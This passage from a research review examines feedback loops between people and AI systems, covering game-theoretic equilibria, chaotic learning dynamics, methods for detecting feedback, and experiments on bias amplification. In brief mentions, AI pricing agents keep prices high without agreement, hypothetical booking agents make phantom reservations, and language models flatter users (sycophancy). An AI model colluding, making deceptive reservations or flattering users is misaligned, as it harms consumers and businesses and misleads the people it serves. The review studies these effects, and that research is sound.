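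Lopsided arrangements can also last. One player could pick Y every third round while the other keeps picking X, for averages of 66.7 and 46.7. Both beat the 40 that would follow a breakdown. According to the *folk theorem*, players who can see each other's moves and care enough about later rounds can sustain any feasible averages that give each of them more than a hostile opponent could hold them to. Two sellers can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, which is one reason economists test AI pricing agents. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

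Which equilibrium a population reaches depends partly on how its members learn. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) model a large population that repeatedly chooses between two routes, much like the two-road choice in experiments with people and AI agents. Each route's travel time is proportional to its traffic. In their example, the travel times are equal when 30% of travellers take the first route, and any mix of habits that averages 30% across the population is a Nash equilibrium. Two groups of equal size start with 20% and 60% of their members on that route, and the second group learns three times as fast. If both learn slowly enough to settle, the model's formula puts them at about 17% and 43%. With the speeds swapped, they end at about 8% and 52%, so in both cases the slower group stays closer to where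 it started.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They argue that the timing and scale of an AI system's release could tip a society into a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave. In their main hypothetical example, competing booking agents make phantom reservations, restaurants overbook in response, and dining rooms are half empty despite being fully booked.

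Evolutionary models, in which people tend to copy successful strategies, provide some support for tipping. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe models in which a small fraction of artificial agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among everyone else. The benefit depends on how strongly people favour the more successful strategy. These models typically assume that the artificial agents act independently, which would be wrong if one company ran them all.

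### Moving first

The order of moves also matters. Suppose two farms bring crates of fruit to a market where the price per crate, in dollars, is 120 minus the total number of crates, and growing the fruit costs nothing. If the farms choose their quantities at the same time, in equilibrium each brings 40 crates, the price is $40, and each earns $1,600.

If one farm instead commits first to bringing L crates, the other's best reply is (120 − L)/2, which makes the price (120 − L)/2 as well. The first farm's revenue, L(120 − L)/2, is highest at 60 crates. The second then brings 30, the price falls to $30, and the farms earn $1,800 and $900 respectively. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side moves first and anticipates the other's best reply. The leader benefits only because it cannot go back on its choice, even though it would earn more by selling 45 crates once the follower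 has brought 30.

A developer who aims for a performatively optimal model, instead of simply retraining, is also a Stackelberg leader, because she works out how people would react to each model before choosing one.

### A new road that slows everyone down

Sometimes a game's only equilibrium is a bad one. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city through either North or South. The road from the suburb to North is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from North to the city is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

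The council then opens a link from North to South that takes no time to drive. Even with every driver on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so each driver does better by using both narrow roads. When all 4,000 do this, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back, because either old route now takes 85 minutes. The new link has made everyone's trip longer, an effect called *Braess's paradox*.

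The *price of anarchy* is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a planner could achieve. Here a planner would send 500 drivers over the link and split the rest evenly, for an average trip of about 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. It can never exceed 4/3 when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here.

Each driver has a best route whatever the others do, so the paradox can arise without anyone guessing what the others are thinking. But it depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the same link would cut the trip from 55 minutes to 40.

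### Learning in circles

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails on a coin. Ann wins a point from Bob if the coins match, and he wins a point from her if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose that they learn by small steps, each moving in the direction that would have raised their own average score. This is *gradient learning*. If Ann's chance of heads is 1/2 + x and Bob's is 1/2 + y, her average score is 4xy and his is −4xy. She therefore gains by leaning the same way as Bob, and he gains by leaning away from her:

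- x(t+1) = x(t) + k·y(t)
- y(t+1) = y(t) − k·x(t)

The table starts with Ann slightly too fond of heads and sets k, the step size, to 0.5.

| Chance of heads (%) | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 60 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| Bob | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36.3 | 35 | 37.2 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 63.1 |

Bob shifts to tails to avoid matching Ann, she follows him, and he turns back towards heads. Each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + k²), or about 1.118 here with k = 0.5, and by round 16 Bob has stopped showing heads. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. If Bob waits to see Ann's new position before he adjusts his own, the distance stops growing, but they keep cycling around the equilibrium. If they instead adjust at the same time and each forgets a fifth of their existing lean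 every round, the multiplier becomes √(0.8² + 0.5²), or about 0.94, and they settle at the equilibrium.

*Replicator learning*, which comes from evolutionary biology, makes a move more likely in proportion to how likely it already is and how far it beats the player's average score. If Ann's chance of heads is p and Bob's is q, then

- dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
- dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

These equations keep the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. If Ann starts at 60% and Bob at 50%, they pass through 50% and 40%, then 40% and 50%, then 50% and 60%, and return to where they began. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* illustrates this cycling, which occurs from any starting point where both players use both moves, except the equilibrium. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives equations of this type for programs that see only their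 own rewards, so players need not know that they are in a game.

*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found that people's choices also cycle persistently when groups play the game in a laboratory. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 people played 100 rounds each, with different rewards for winning. The Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, whatever the reward, but groups strayed far from it more often when a win paid only slightly more than a tie. Evolutionary models predict this difference, unlike the Nash equilibrium.

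### Chaos

Unlike a cycle, a *chaotic* path never repeats. Tiny differences in the starting point grow until the paths look nothing alike, so long-range forecasts fail even if nothing happens by chance. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in replicator learning of rock-paper-scissors. They changed the game so that a tie gave one player a small amount and took the same amount from the other. When ties were worth nothing, every path they simulated was regular. When a tie was worth 0.25 of a win, three of the five starting points they report in detail led to chaos, and at 0.5 four did.

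The players' average scores still equalled those at the Nash equilibrium, although individual rounds varied more. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, since an opponent could exploit any regular pattern.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examined how common such behaviour is. Galla and Farmer drew payoffs at random for two-player games with 50 moves each, and simulated players who gradually came to favour moves with a good record. Play tended to settle when memories were short and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. When memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated, play usually ended in cycles or chaos. In the chaotic games, periods of small changes in payoffs alternated with bursts of large ones, much as in financial markets.

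The learning rule roughly fits how people behave in experiments, but mostly in games with few moves. It assumes that players learn as much from moves they did not make as from those they did. Estimates of how much people do this range from not at all to almost fully, depending on the game.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, showed that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In a 2016 preprint of that study, competitive games led to cycles or chaos, while cooperative games had many resting points, which again raises the problem of which one is selected. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves.

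*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more hopeful result. It considers games with many players and few moves each that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In almost all of them, a simple rule leads the players to such an equilibrium, though the paper does not show that anyone follows this rule. The result is consistent with that of Sanders and colleagues, who consider games with very many moves and a rule meant to describe people.

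Chaos can also arise without a conflict of interest. In the two-route model, everybody wants to avoid congestion. The formula implies that the resting point for the groups that end at 17% and 43% becomes unstable if both learn about 4.6 times faster than the example's basic rates. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if the routes have different costs and every group learns fast enough, the behaviour is chaotic, however varied the groups are. The share on the first route still averages 30% over time, but the swings raise total costs. If the share alternated between 0% and 60%, for example, total costs would be about 43% higher than at a steady 30%, because most travellers would be on whichever route was overcrowded.

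### Could a better learning rule always work?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that for some games no learning rule of a certain kind always leads the players to a Nash equilibrium, given a strict definition of success. Their theorem covers every rule in which the players' current strategies alone determine their next ones, without chance or memory, and in which small changes in the current strategies produce small changes in the next ones.

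Milionis and colleagues' proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose infinitely many equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. The space of all possible strategies has no hole, so no rule can draw the whole space smoothly onto the loop without moving points already on it, just as a rubber disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. Some starting points must therefore lead somewhere other than an equilibrium, or the players must sometimes leave an equilibrium they have reached. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, and this version applies to a wider range of games.

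In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that their result depends heavily on the choice of game and the definition of success. The game in the main proof relies on exact coincidences between payoffs, which almost no game has. The definition of success also requires a whole connected set of equilibria to attract the players evenly, so it isn't enough for them to end up at one of those equilibria. With a looser definition, the trivial rule of choosing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it succeeds in every game.

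Someone has to find the equilibrium first, and no known method does this efficiently for all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that for every rule guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even a single step can be too hard to compute. Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that some rules involving chance almost always reach an approximate equilibrium, which partly avoids the problem. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about real learners than the simulations of particular learning rules.

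In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list destabilising dynamics as one of seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. These dynamics include feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions and distributional shift. In a *phase transition*, a small change, such as a few extra agents, abruptly alters the behaviour of the whole system. *Distributional shift* means that agents face conditions unlike those they trained on, in this case because other agents have adapted.

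### Several forecasters of the same outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, found a phase transition of this kind among forecasters. Retraining can overshoot even with a single forecaster. They studied several forecasters predicting the same outcome, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they predict. In their model, each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction with a certain strength, which could represent a fund's capital. The sum of these strengths is the collective influence L. In each round, every forecaster adjusts its model to reduce its own error, at a learning rate η.

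For a given L, if the learning rates are low enough, the forecasters normally converge on models that are both performatively stable and optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, a large enough L produces chaos. In the paper's numerical example, a model divides its weight between two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. Near that point, each round multiplies a small error by

1 − 4.2η(1 + L)

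At a learning rate of 0.05, the size of this factor stays below 1 as long as L is less than about 8.5. If each forecaster has a strength of 1, eight will settle, but a ninth will set off lasting oscillations. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 18 forecasters. Piliouras and Yu's simulation was chaotic at L = 14, and remained so when the forecasters had only noisy data. The forecasters overcorrect, as a navigation app does when it corrects a delay by more than twice its size. Each responds to the shared error as though the others were not adjusting their forecasts, so the total correction grows with their number.

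The proof of chaos assumes that all the forecasters learn at the same rate, and it follows a group that starts with identical models. These are strong assumptions, because identical learners overcorrect together. But Bielawski and colleagues' result for a closely related learning rule suggests that variety alone would not prevent chaos if everyone learned fast.

### Checking AI output less and less

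People who use AI can also affect one another through the knowledge they share. Suppose that ten colleagues each add an AI-written entry to a common database. Checking an entry takes its author 3 hours. If an entry goes unchecked, each of the ten loses an average of 1 hour to its errors. An author who skips the check therefore saves 3 hours and loses only 1, while the other nine lose 9 hours between them. If all ten skip the check, each saves 3 hours but loses 10.

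Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the X-or-Y game. The best result for an individual is to delegate carelessly while others check, followed by everyone checking, nobody checking, and being the only one who checks. Hila argues that people may then become locked in, and expresses the benefit of delegating as

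U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is the advantage of working the same way as others. Beyond some level of adoption, quality falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. People may keep delegating anyway because of the advantage r.

Hila assumes these payoffs without measuring or simulating anything. The equation also leaves out the benefit of checking, which people would need to compare with U(n) to decide whether to switch back. If quality drops by more than r × C for each additional user, delegation becomes less attractive as it spreads. People would then start checking again, unless checking had become even less worthwhile, perhaps because they had lost the skill.

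Hila considers two other outcomes plausible. In one, a persistent minority of careful users prevents complete lock-in. In the other, institutions impose rules such as audits and requirements to document sources, which change the payoffs. In the database example, an author who skips a check is 2 hours better off, so any penalty worth more than 2 hours would make checking the better choice.

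## Methods for showing that a feedback loop is at work

All of these models assume rules for how each party responds. In a real system the rules are unknown, and two parties can drift in the same direction for unrelated reasons. To find out whether a feedback loop is responsible, researchers compare the system with a version missing one link.

### Cutting a link

Suppose a group of people discuss a rumour with a chatbot for 20 rounds, and their average confidence in it ends at 80%. A second group, without a chatbot, ends at 60%. The chatbot accounts for the 20-point difference, but this doesn't show feedback, because reading 20 rounds of persuasive text might have had the same effect. So a third group gets replies that the chatbot wrote for people in the first group. They read the same kind of text, but nothing they write affects what they read next. If they end at 65%, reading accounts for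 5 of the 20 points and the loop for the other 15.

Psychologists call the third group a *yoked control*. The design works best when the AI contributes something simple, such as a price or a rating, because replies meant for somebody else soon stop making sense in free conversation.

Simulations avoid this difficulty because both versions can start from the same state and use the same random numbers, so only the link differs. Chandra and colleagues used a control of this kind, a bot that made things up at random.

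The result also depends on when the researcher cuts the link. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that taking an AI away from a long-term user shows what she can do now, but not what she could have done had she never used it. Finding that out requires a group that works without AI from the start. In Heydari's example, performance falls from 90 to 85 with the AI and from 80 to 70 without it, so the AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 to 15.

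When an experiment would be unethical, as with people who are having delusions, researchers can instead remove one direction of influence from a statistical model and check whether the fit worsens. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compares two models of chat logs, one with influence in both directions and one without the path from chatbot to user. The full model fit better. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, was −128,698.67, compared with −130,192.91 for the reduced model.

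The full model's three extra parameters would almost never produce a gap this large by chance. But the gap is spread over about 181,000 user messages, so the full model gave each message's correct label (delusional or not) only about 0.8% more probability on average. With this much data, a link can be highly statistically significant and still improve the average prediction only slightly.

### Granger causality

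This comparison builds on a 1969 idea by the economist Clive Granger. A *Granger-causes* B if A's past improves the forecast of B beyond what B's own past can provide. In the simplest version, a researcher fits two equations:

- B(t) = c + d·B(t−1)
- B(t) = c + d·B(t−1) + e·A(t−1)

If the second forecasts clearly better, A Granger-causes B. Evidence for a loop requires the same result in the other direction too.

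A hidden third factor can produce both results without any loop. Imagine two petrol stations, A and B, that never look at each other's prices. Both depend on a wholesale cost that is equally likely to be high or low, and stays the same all week. In a high-cost week, each station independently charges a high price on a random 80% of days, and in a low-cost week on 20%. A researcher who sees the prices but not the wholesale cost would make these forecasts for the next day of the same week:

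| B's price today | A's price today | Chance that B's price is high tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| High | Unknown | 68% |
| High | High | 76% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| Low | Unknown | 32% |
| Low | High | 50% |
| Low | Low | 24% |

After a high price at B, learning A's price changes the forecast for B from 68% to either 76% or 50%. The stations are identical, so B's price improves the forecast for A just as much. The data therefore pass the test in both directions, although neither station influences the other. This happens because each price gives some information about the hidden cost, and the two together give more than either alone. Using more of B's own price history would reduce what A's price adds, but not to zero while the cost remains uncertain.

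An experiment would show that the pattern only looks like a feedback loop. If the researcher set A's price by tossing a coin, the price would no longer carry information about the wholesale cost, so the forecast for B after a high price would stay at 68%, whatever A charged.

Granger warned about missing variables, as *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) notes. In that paper's simulations, a hidden common cause led to a wrong result in the standard test, and repeating the test on the data in reverse order could not rule out such a cause. The timing of the hidden factor also matters. If the wholesale cost changed at random every day and reached both stations at once, today's prices would not help forecast tomorrow's. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) finds the same in simulations, but it also finds false influence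 when a hidden input reaches one series later than the other.

*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves that a hidden cause can imitate one-way influence only if it affects the two variables with different delays. It therefore suggests discarding two-way results, which are more suspect. This is little help in studying feedback, because it discards real loops along with false ones. According to *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026), some newer methods can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they cannot recover the cause itself.

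A real feedback loop should normally pass the test in both directions, so failing in either direction is evidence against a loop. But a real loop can still fail. If a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, the temperature doesn't vary, so it can't be used to predict anything. Daily records can also miss a loop between two programs that respond to each other within minutes.

### When the control group is part of the loop

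Random assignment deals with hidden common causes, but its results can still be wrong on shared platforms, where users affect each other. The usual test gives a new feature to a random half of the users and compares them with the rest. This assumes that each user's outcome depends only on which version that user gets. The assumption fails when the two groups affect each other, a problem called *interference*. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, lists interference among the main limitations of controlled studies.

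Suppose two neighbouring holiday flats get 20 bookings each, and the website raises its fee on one of them. Three guests give up on the trip and one books the flat next door, leaving the flats with 16 and 21 bookings. Comparing the two flats gives an estimated loss of 5 bookings. If the website raised the fee on both, nobody would gain by moving next door, and each flat would lose only 3.

One remedy is *cluster randomisation*, which gives the same version to a whole group of users or items that affect one another. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested it on 2.6 million Airbnb listings. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session into clusters of up to 1,000. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower fees to each listing separately. In the rest,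 every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing in the first test and 0.277 in the second. Interference therefore accounted for about 20% of the first estimate, give or take 9 percentage points. The true share is probably larger, because some guests compare listings from different clusters. This comparison is also a way of cutting links, since clustering removes most of the competition between listings with different fees.

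Clustering reduces precision because listings in the same cluster share local conditions, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated listings. The two estimates had similar standard errors (0.013 and 0.012), although the clustered test had three times as many listings. These figures imply that clustering needs two to three times as many listings for the same precision. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) reports a similar trade-off in a simulated marketplace, where clustering cut the bias by up to 62% but made the estimates much more variable.

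In an A/B test of recommendation algorithms, users can affect each other even when they aren't competing for anything, because the algorithms often learn from the same pool of data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm whose users engage more with recent posts. The old algorithm also trains on their clicks, so it may start to promote recent posts, and the test will then understate the difference between the two algorithms. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) called this *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found it in a large test on a global recommender system. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data reduces the bias, but each then has less data than it would if the whole platform used it.

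A *switchback experiment* gives everyone the same version of a system at any one time and switches between versions at random. Ride-hailing companies use it to test fare algorithms, because giving new fares to half the drivers in a city would also change business for the other half. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives an example in which two weeks of hourly periods provide 336 observations, regardless of the number of drivers in the city.

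Effects also carry over from one period to the next. Drivers who come out for high fares at five o'clock may still be on the road at six. Bojinov and colleagues say surge-pricing effects usually last one or two hours. To limit this carryover, a company can discard the data from just after each switch, but if it switches every six hours and discards the first two, it loses a third of its data. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that if no data are discarded, the error of a standard switchback can shrink no faster than one over the cube root of the experiment's length. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times for independent observations.

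Switchbacks are poorly suited to slow feedback loops. Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. Similarly, a person who has gradually learned to trust an AI will still trust it after the next switch. Longer periods would help, but the market may change during a long test. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) describes this as a basic conflict in the method.

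Measuring an effect is even harder when researchers can't tell people from machines. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulated a network in which people responded positively to a treatment and unidentified AI agents responded negatively. Two runs from the same starting state, one with nobody treated and one with everybody treated, showed that the true effect on people was about 0.5 on the outcome scale. In a third run, with only some members treated, standard estimates stayed near zero.

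### Estimating the loop gain

Whether a loop will settle depends on its gain, which researchers can estimate from *response curves*. They set one party's behaviour at several levels and record what the other does at each, then repeat this with the roles reversed. The gain is the product of the two curves' slopes.

In the example of the festival whose forecasts attract visitors, suppose the organisers forecast 10,000 visitors one year and 11,000 in another, and get 15,000 and 15,500. Attendance rises by 500 when the forecast rises by 1,000, a slope of 0.5. The organisers normally use each year's attendance as the next forecast, which has a slope of 1. Multiplying the two slopes gives a gain of 0.5, which is below 1, so the loop will settle. Real attendance also depends on the weather, so the organisers would need more than two years of data. Attendance might also level off once the hotels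 are full.

The researcher has to set the levels, because data from the running loop mix the two directions of influence. Suppose each party passes on half of the other's change within the same recording period, and independent outside causes add equal variation to each. The true gain around the loop is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But an ordinary regression of either party on the other gives a slope of (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the apparent gain is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

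Records that show the order in which people and systems act avoid this problem and allow a rough estimate of the effect in each direction. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored each turn of conversations between 505 people and several language models for sycophancy, which for the users meant excessive praise and agreement. An extra point in the model's score predicted an extra 0.057 points in the user's score on the next turn, while an extra point in the user's score predicted an extra 0.151 points in the model's.

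Kirk and colleagues call this mutually reinforcing, and both numbers are indeed positive. Their product is only 0.0086, however, so less than 1% of a change survives one trip round the loop. The calculation should also allow for each party's tendency to repeat itself. If the user keeps a share a of her own score from one turn to the next and the model keeps a share d, the gain for a lasting change is

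0.0086 / ((1 − a)(1 − d))

When both shares are 0.5, this is about 0.034. Both shares would have to exceed about 0.91 for sycophancy to run away. The estimate may be too low, because the regression relates the model's score to the user's score one turn earlier and so probably leaves out the message the model is answering. A hidden factor, such as a change of topic, could also distort it.

### Simulated users

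These methods need many interactions, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) calls tests with real users the gold standard but says they are costly. Many researchers therefore have a language model play the user. A simulated user can repeat a conversation thousands of times from any point, or talk to a chatbot that might harm a real person.

Simulated users resemble people on the surface. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with simulated users had similar numbers of turns and words per turn to those with people, but the simulated users used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took the simulator's place in 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored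 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

A study of a feedback loop most needs to establish how users' behaviour changes when the AI's does. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Users simulated by GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. These simulated users reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes corrected the claim they were supposed to believe.

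Other simulators did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it reproduced the difference but was more than twice as argumentative as real users. A simulator can therefore get the slope of a response rule roughly right and its level wrong, or the reverse. (Language models also did the labelling in this study, and the Opus test covered only 200 conversations.)

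Simulated users also lose interest less often than real ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service and gave the simulator the real history up to a certain point. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulator was almost exactly right about customers who did buy. Telling it that it could be uninterested or impatient made its messages less eager overall, but mostly shifted the error to customers who bought.

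Huang and Chen both hold the history fixed, so they test only how a user responds at one step. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play their participants through whole conversations. The model's effect on the user was again 0.057, but the user's effect on the model was −0.084, so the model became less flattering when simulated users became more flattering. This turned a weakly reinforcing loop into a weakly self-correcting one. The simulation still reproduced people's broad ranking of the models. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the newer simulators that Huang tested differ from one another, which suggests that researchers should check each one against people.

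Simulated users can also undermine a randomised comparison. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model playing a user fills in details missing from the user's description to suit the conversation. The same "30-year-old man" might become a serious athlete when a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active when the coach speaks generally. If the second man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please rather than because of how the coach spoke.

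To detect whether an experiment is comparing different populations, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about traits that the treatment could not have changed, such as race. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other report one of these traits, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the populations differ. Specifying relevant traits in advance reduced the problem, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

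### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Main threat to validity | Suitable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a link cut | Could this loop produce the outcome? | The assumed response rules may be wrong | Systems too large, slow or dangerous for an experiment |
| Experiment with a yoked control | How much does feedback add to one-way influence? | Replayed responses may not fit the situation | One person and one AI in a short, structured task |
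| Granger test, or a model with one path removed | Does one party's past help predict the other's behaviour? | Hidden common causes | Chat logs and price records |
| Cluster randomisation | What would happen if everyone got the change? | Influence between clusters | Marketplaces and networks that divide into fairly separate groups |
| Switchback experiment | What would happen if the whole system changed? | Effects that carry over after a switch | Ride-hailing and other systems that settle within hours |
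| Response curves | Will a small disturbance grow or die away? | Responses may differ outside the measured range or change over time | Pairs in which researchers can set each party's behaviour |
| Simulated users | What problems might arise with real users? | People may respond differently | Early tests of chatbots and AI agents |

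## Experiments with one person and one AI system

A feedback loop is easiest to study in parts when it involves one person and one AI system, because researchers can write the program and decide exactly what it shows the person. Most of these experiments test one link of the loop at a time, but a few let the person and the program adapt to each other.

### A bias that grew in training

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people could pass a small bias to an AI system and get a larger one back. Their experiments involved 1,401 people. The main one had three stages:

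1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new, evenly balanced sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone, then another 300 with the network as a partner. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own.

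In the third stage, people changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed. More importantly, they also became more likely to answer "more sad" before seeing the network's answer. They gave that first answer 49.9% of the time when working alone and 56.3% of the time with the network. With the network, the rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. People could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen, so they must have learned the bias.

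The network turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15 because its training data were noisy. To match as many labels as possible, a network should give the most common answer for each set. If 53 in 100 people would call an ambiguous set more sad, the network should answer "more sad" every time. If a bias raises the number who would call a clearly happy set more sad from 20 in 100 to 23, the network's best answer stays the same. A slight bias therefore changes the best answer only for sets on which people are almost evenly split, and noisier labelling produces more of those sets.

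Glickman and Sharot checked this by changing the labels used to train the network. With correct labels, the network's bias was 1 point. When they switched 3% of those labels, the bias was 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", the network classified every set as "more sad", a bias of 50 points. The participants' own labels, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these extremes. The amplification also depends on forcing the network to give one answer per set. If it had given well-calibrated probabilities of "more sad" instead, they would have averaged about 53%.

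### Human partners and false labels

To see whether people would also amplify the bias, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people. Each saw 100 sets with answers from the first group, then judged ten new sets alone. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then received their answers in place of the network's.

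In two further versions, the researchers lied to participants about the partner. The table shows how far participants' first answers rose above their own baseline in each version.

| Source of partner's answers | Partner's label | Rise in "more sad" (points) | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
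| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Whether people deferred immediately depended mostly on the label, since they deferred to human answers labelled as AI almost as often as to the real network. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers. The human partners in the bottom row were only about a third as biased as the network, so that result doesn't show that people resist bias from other people.

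In another experiment, an accurate AI made people more accurate. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They worked with three simple programs in turn: one always correct, one about 25 points too high and one randomly wrong. Each time, they answered before seeing the program's response. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on less than a tenth of its bias. They believed that the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to people's usual variation.

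Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, but measured only its effect on people. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six faces, each from a different combination of race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw the generated pictures, the share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%.

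### One turn of the loop

In the face experiment, the bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the network and 6.4 in the last group. One trip round the loop therefore roughly doubled the bias, giving a loop gain of about 2.

Glickman and Sharot tested each step of the feedback loop separately, with different people at each stage. They did not retrain the network on the last group's answers and run the loop again, so we can only infer whether the bias would keep growing.

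There are reasons to expect the bias to grow more slowly. The network had multiplied it by five, and could not keep doing so because the maximum is 50 points. If the last group's answers were also more consistent than the first group's, the network would have fewer evenly split sets to flip. People also tend to correct themselves. In the first group, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the opening block to 51.9% afterwards, without any feedback. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts after people stop interacting with the AI.

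A direct test would keep the same people for several rounds and retrain the network on their answers each time. A yoked control group would work with a network trained on somebody else's answers.

### A machine that learns how its partner responds

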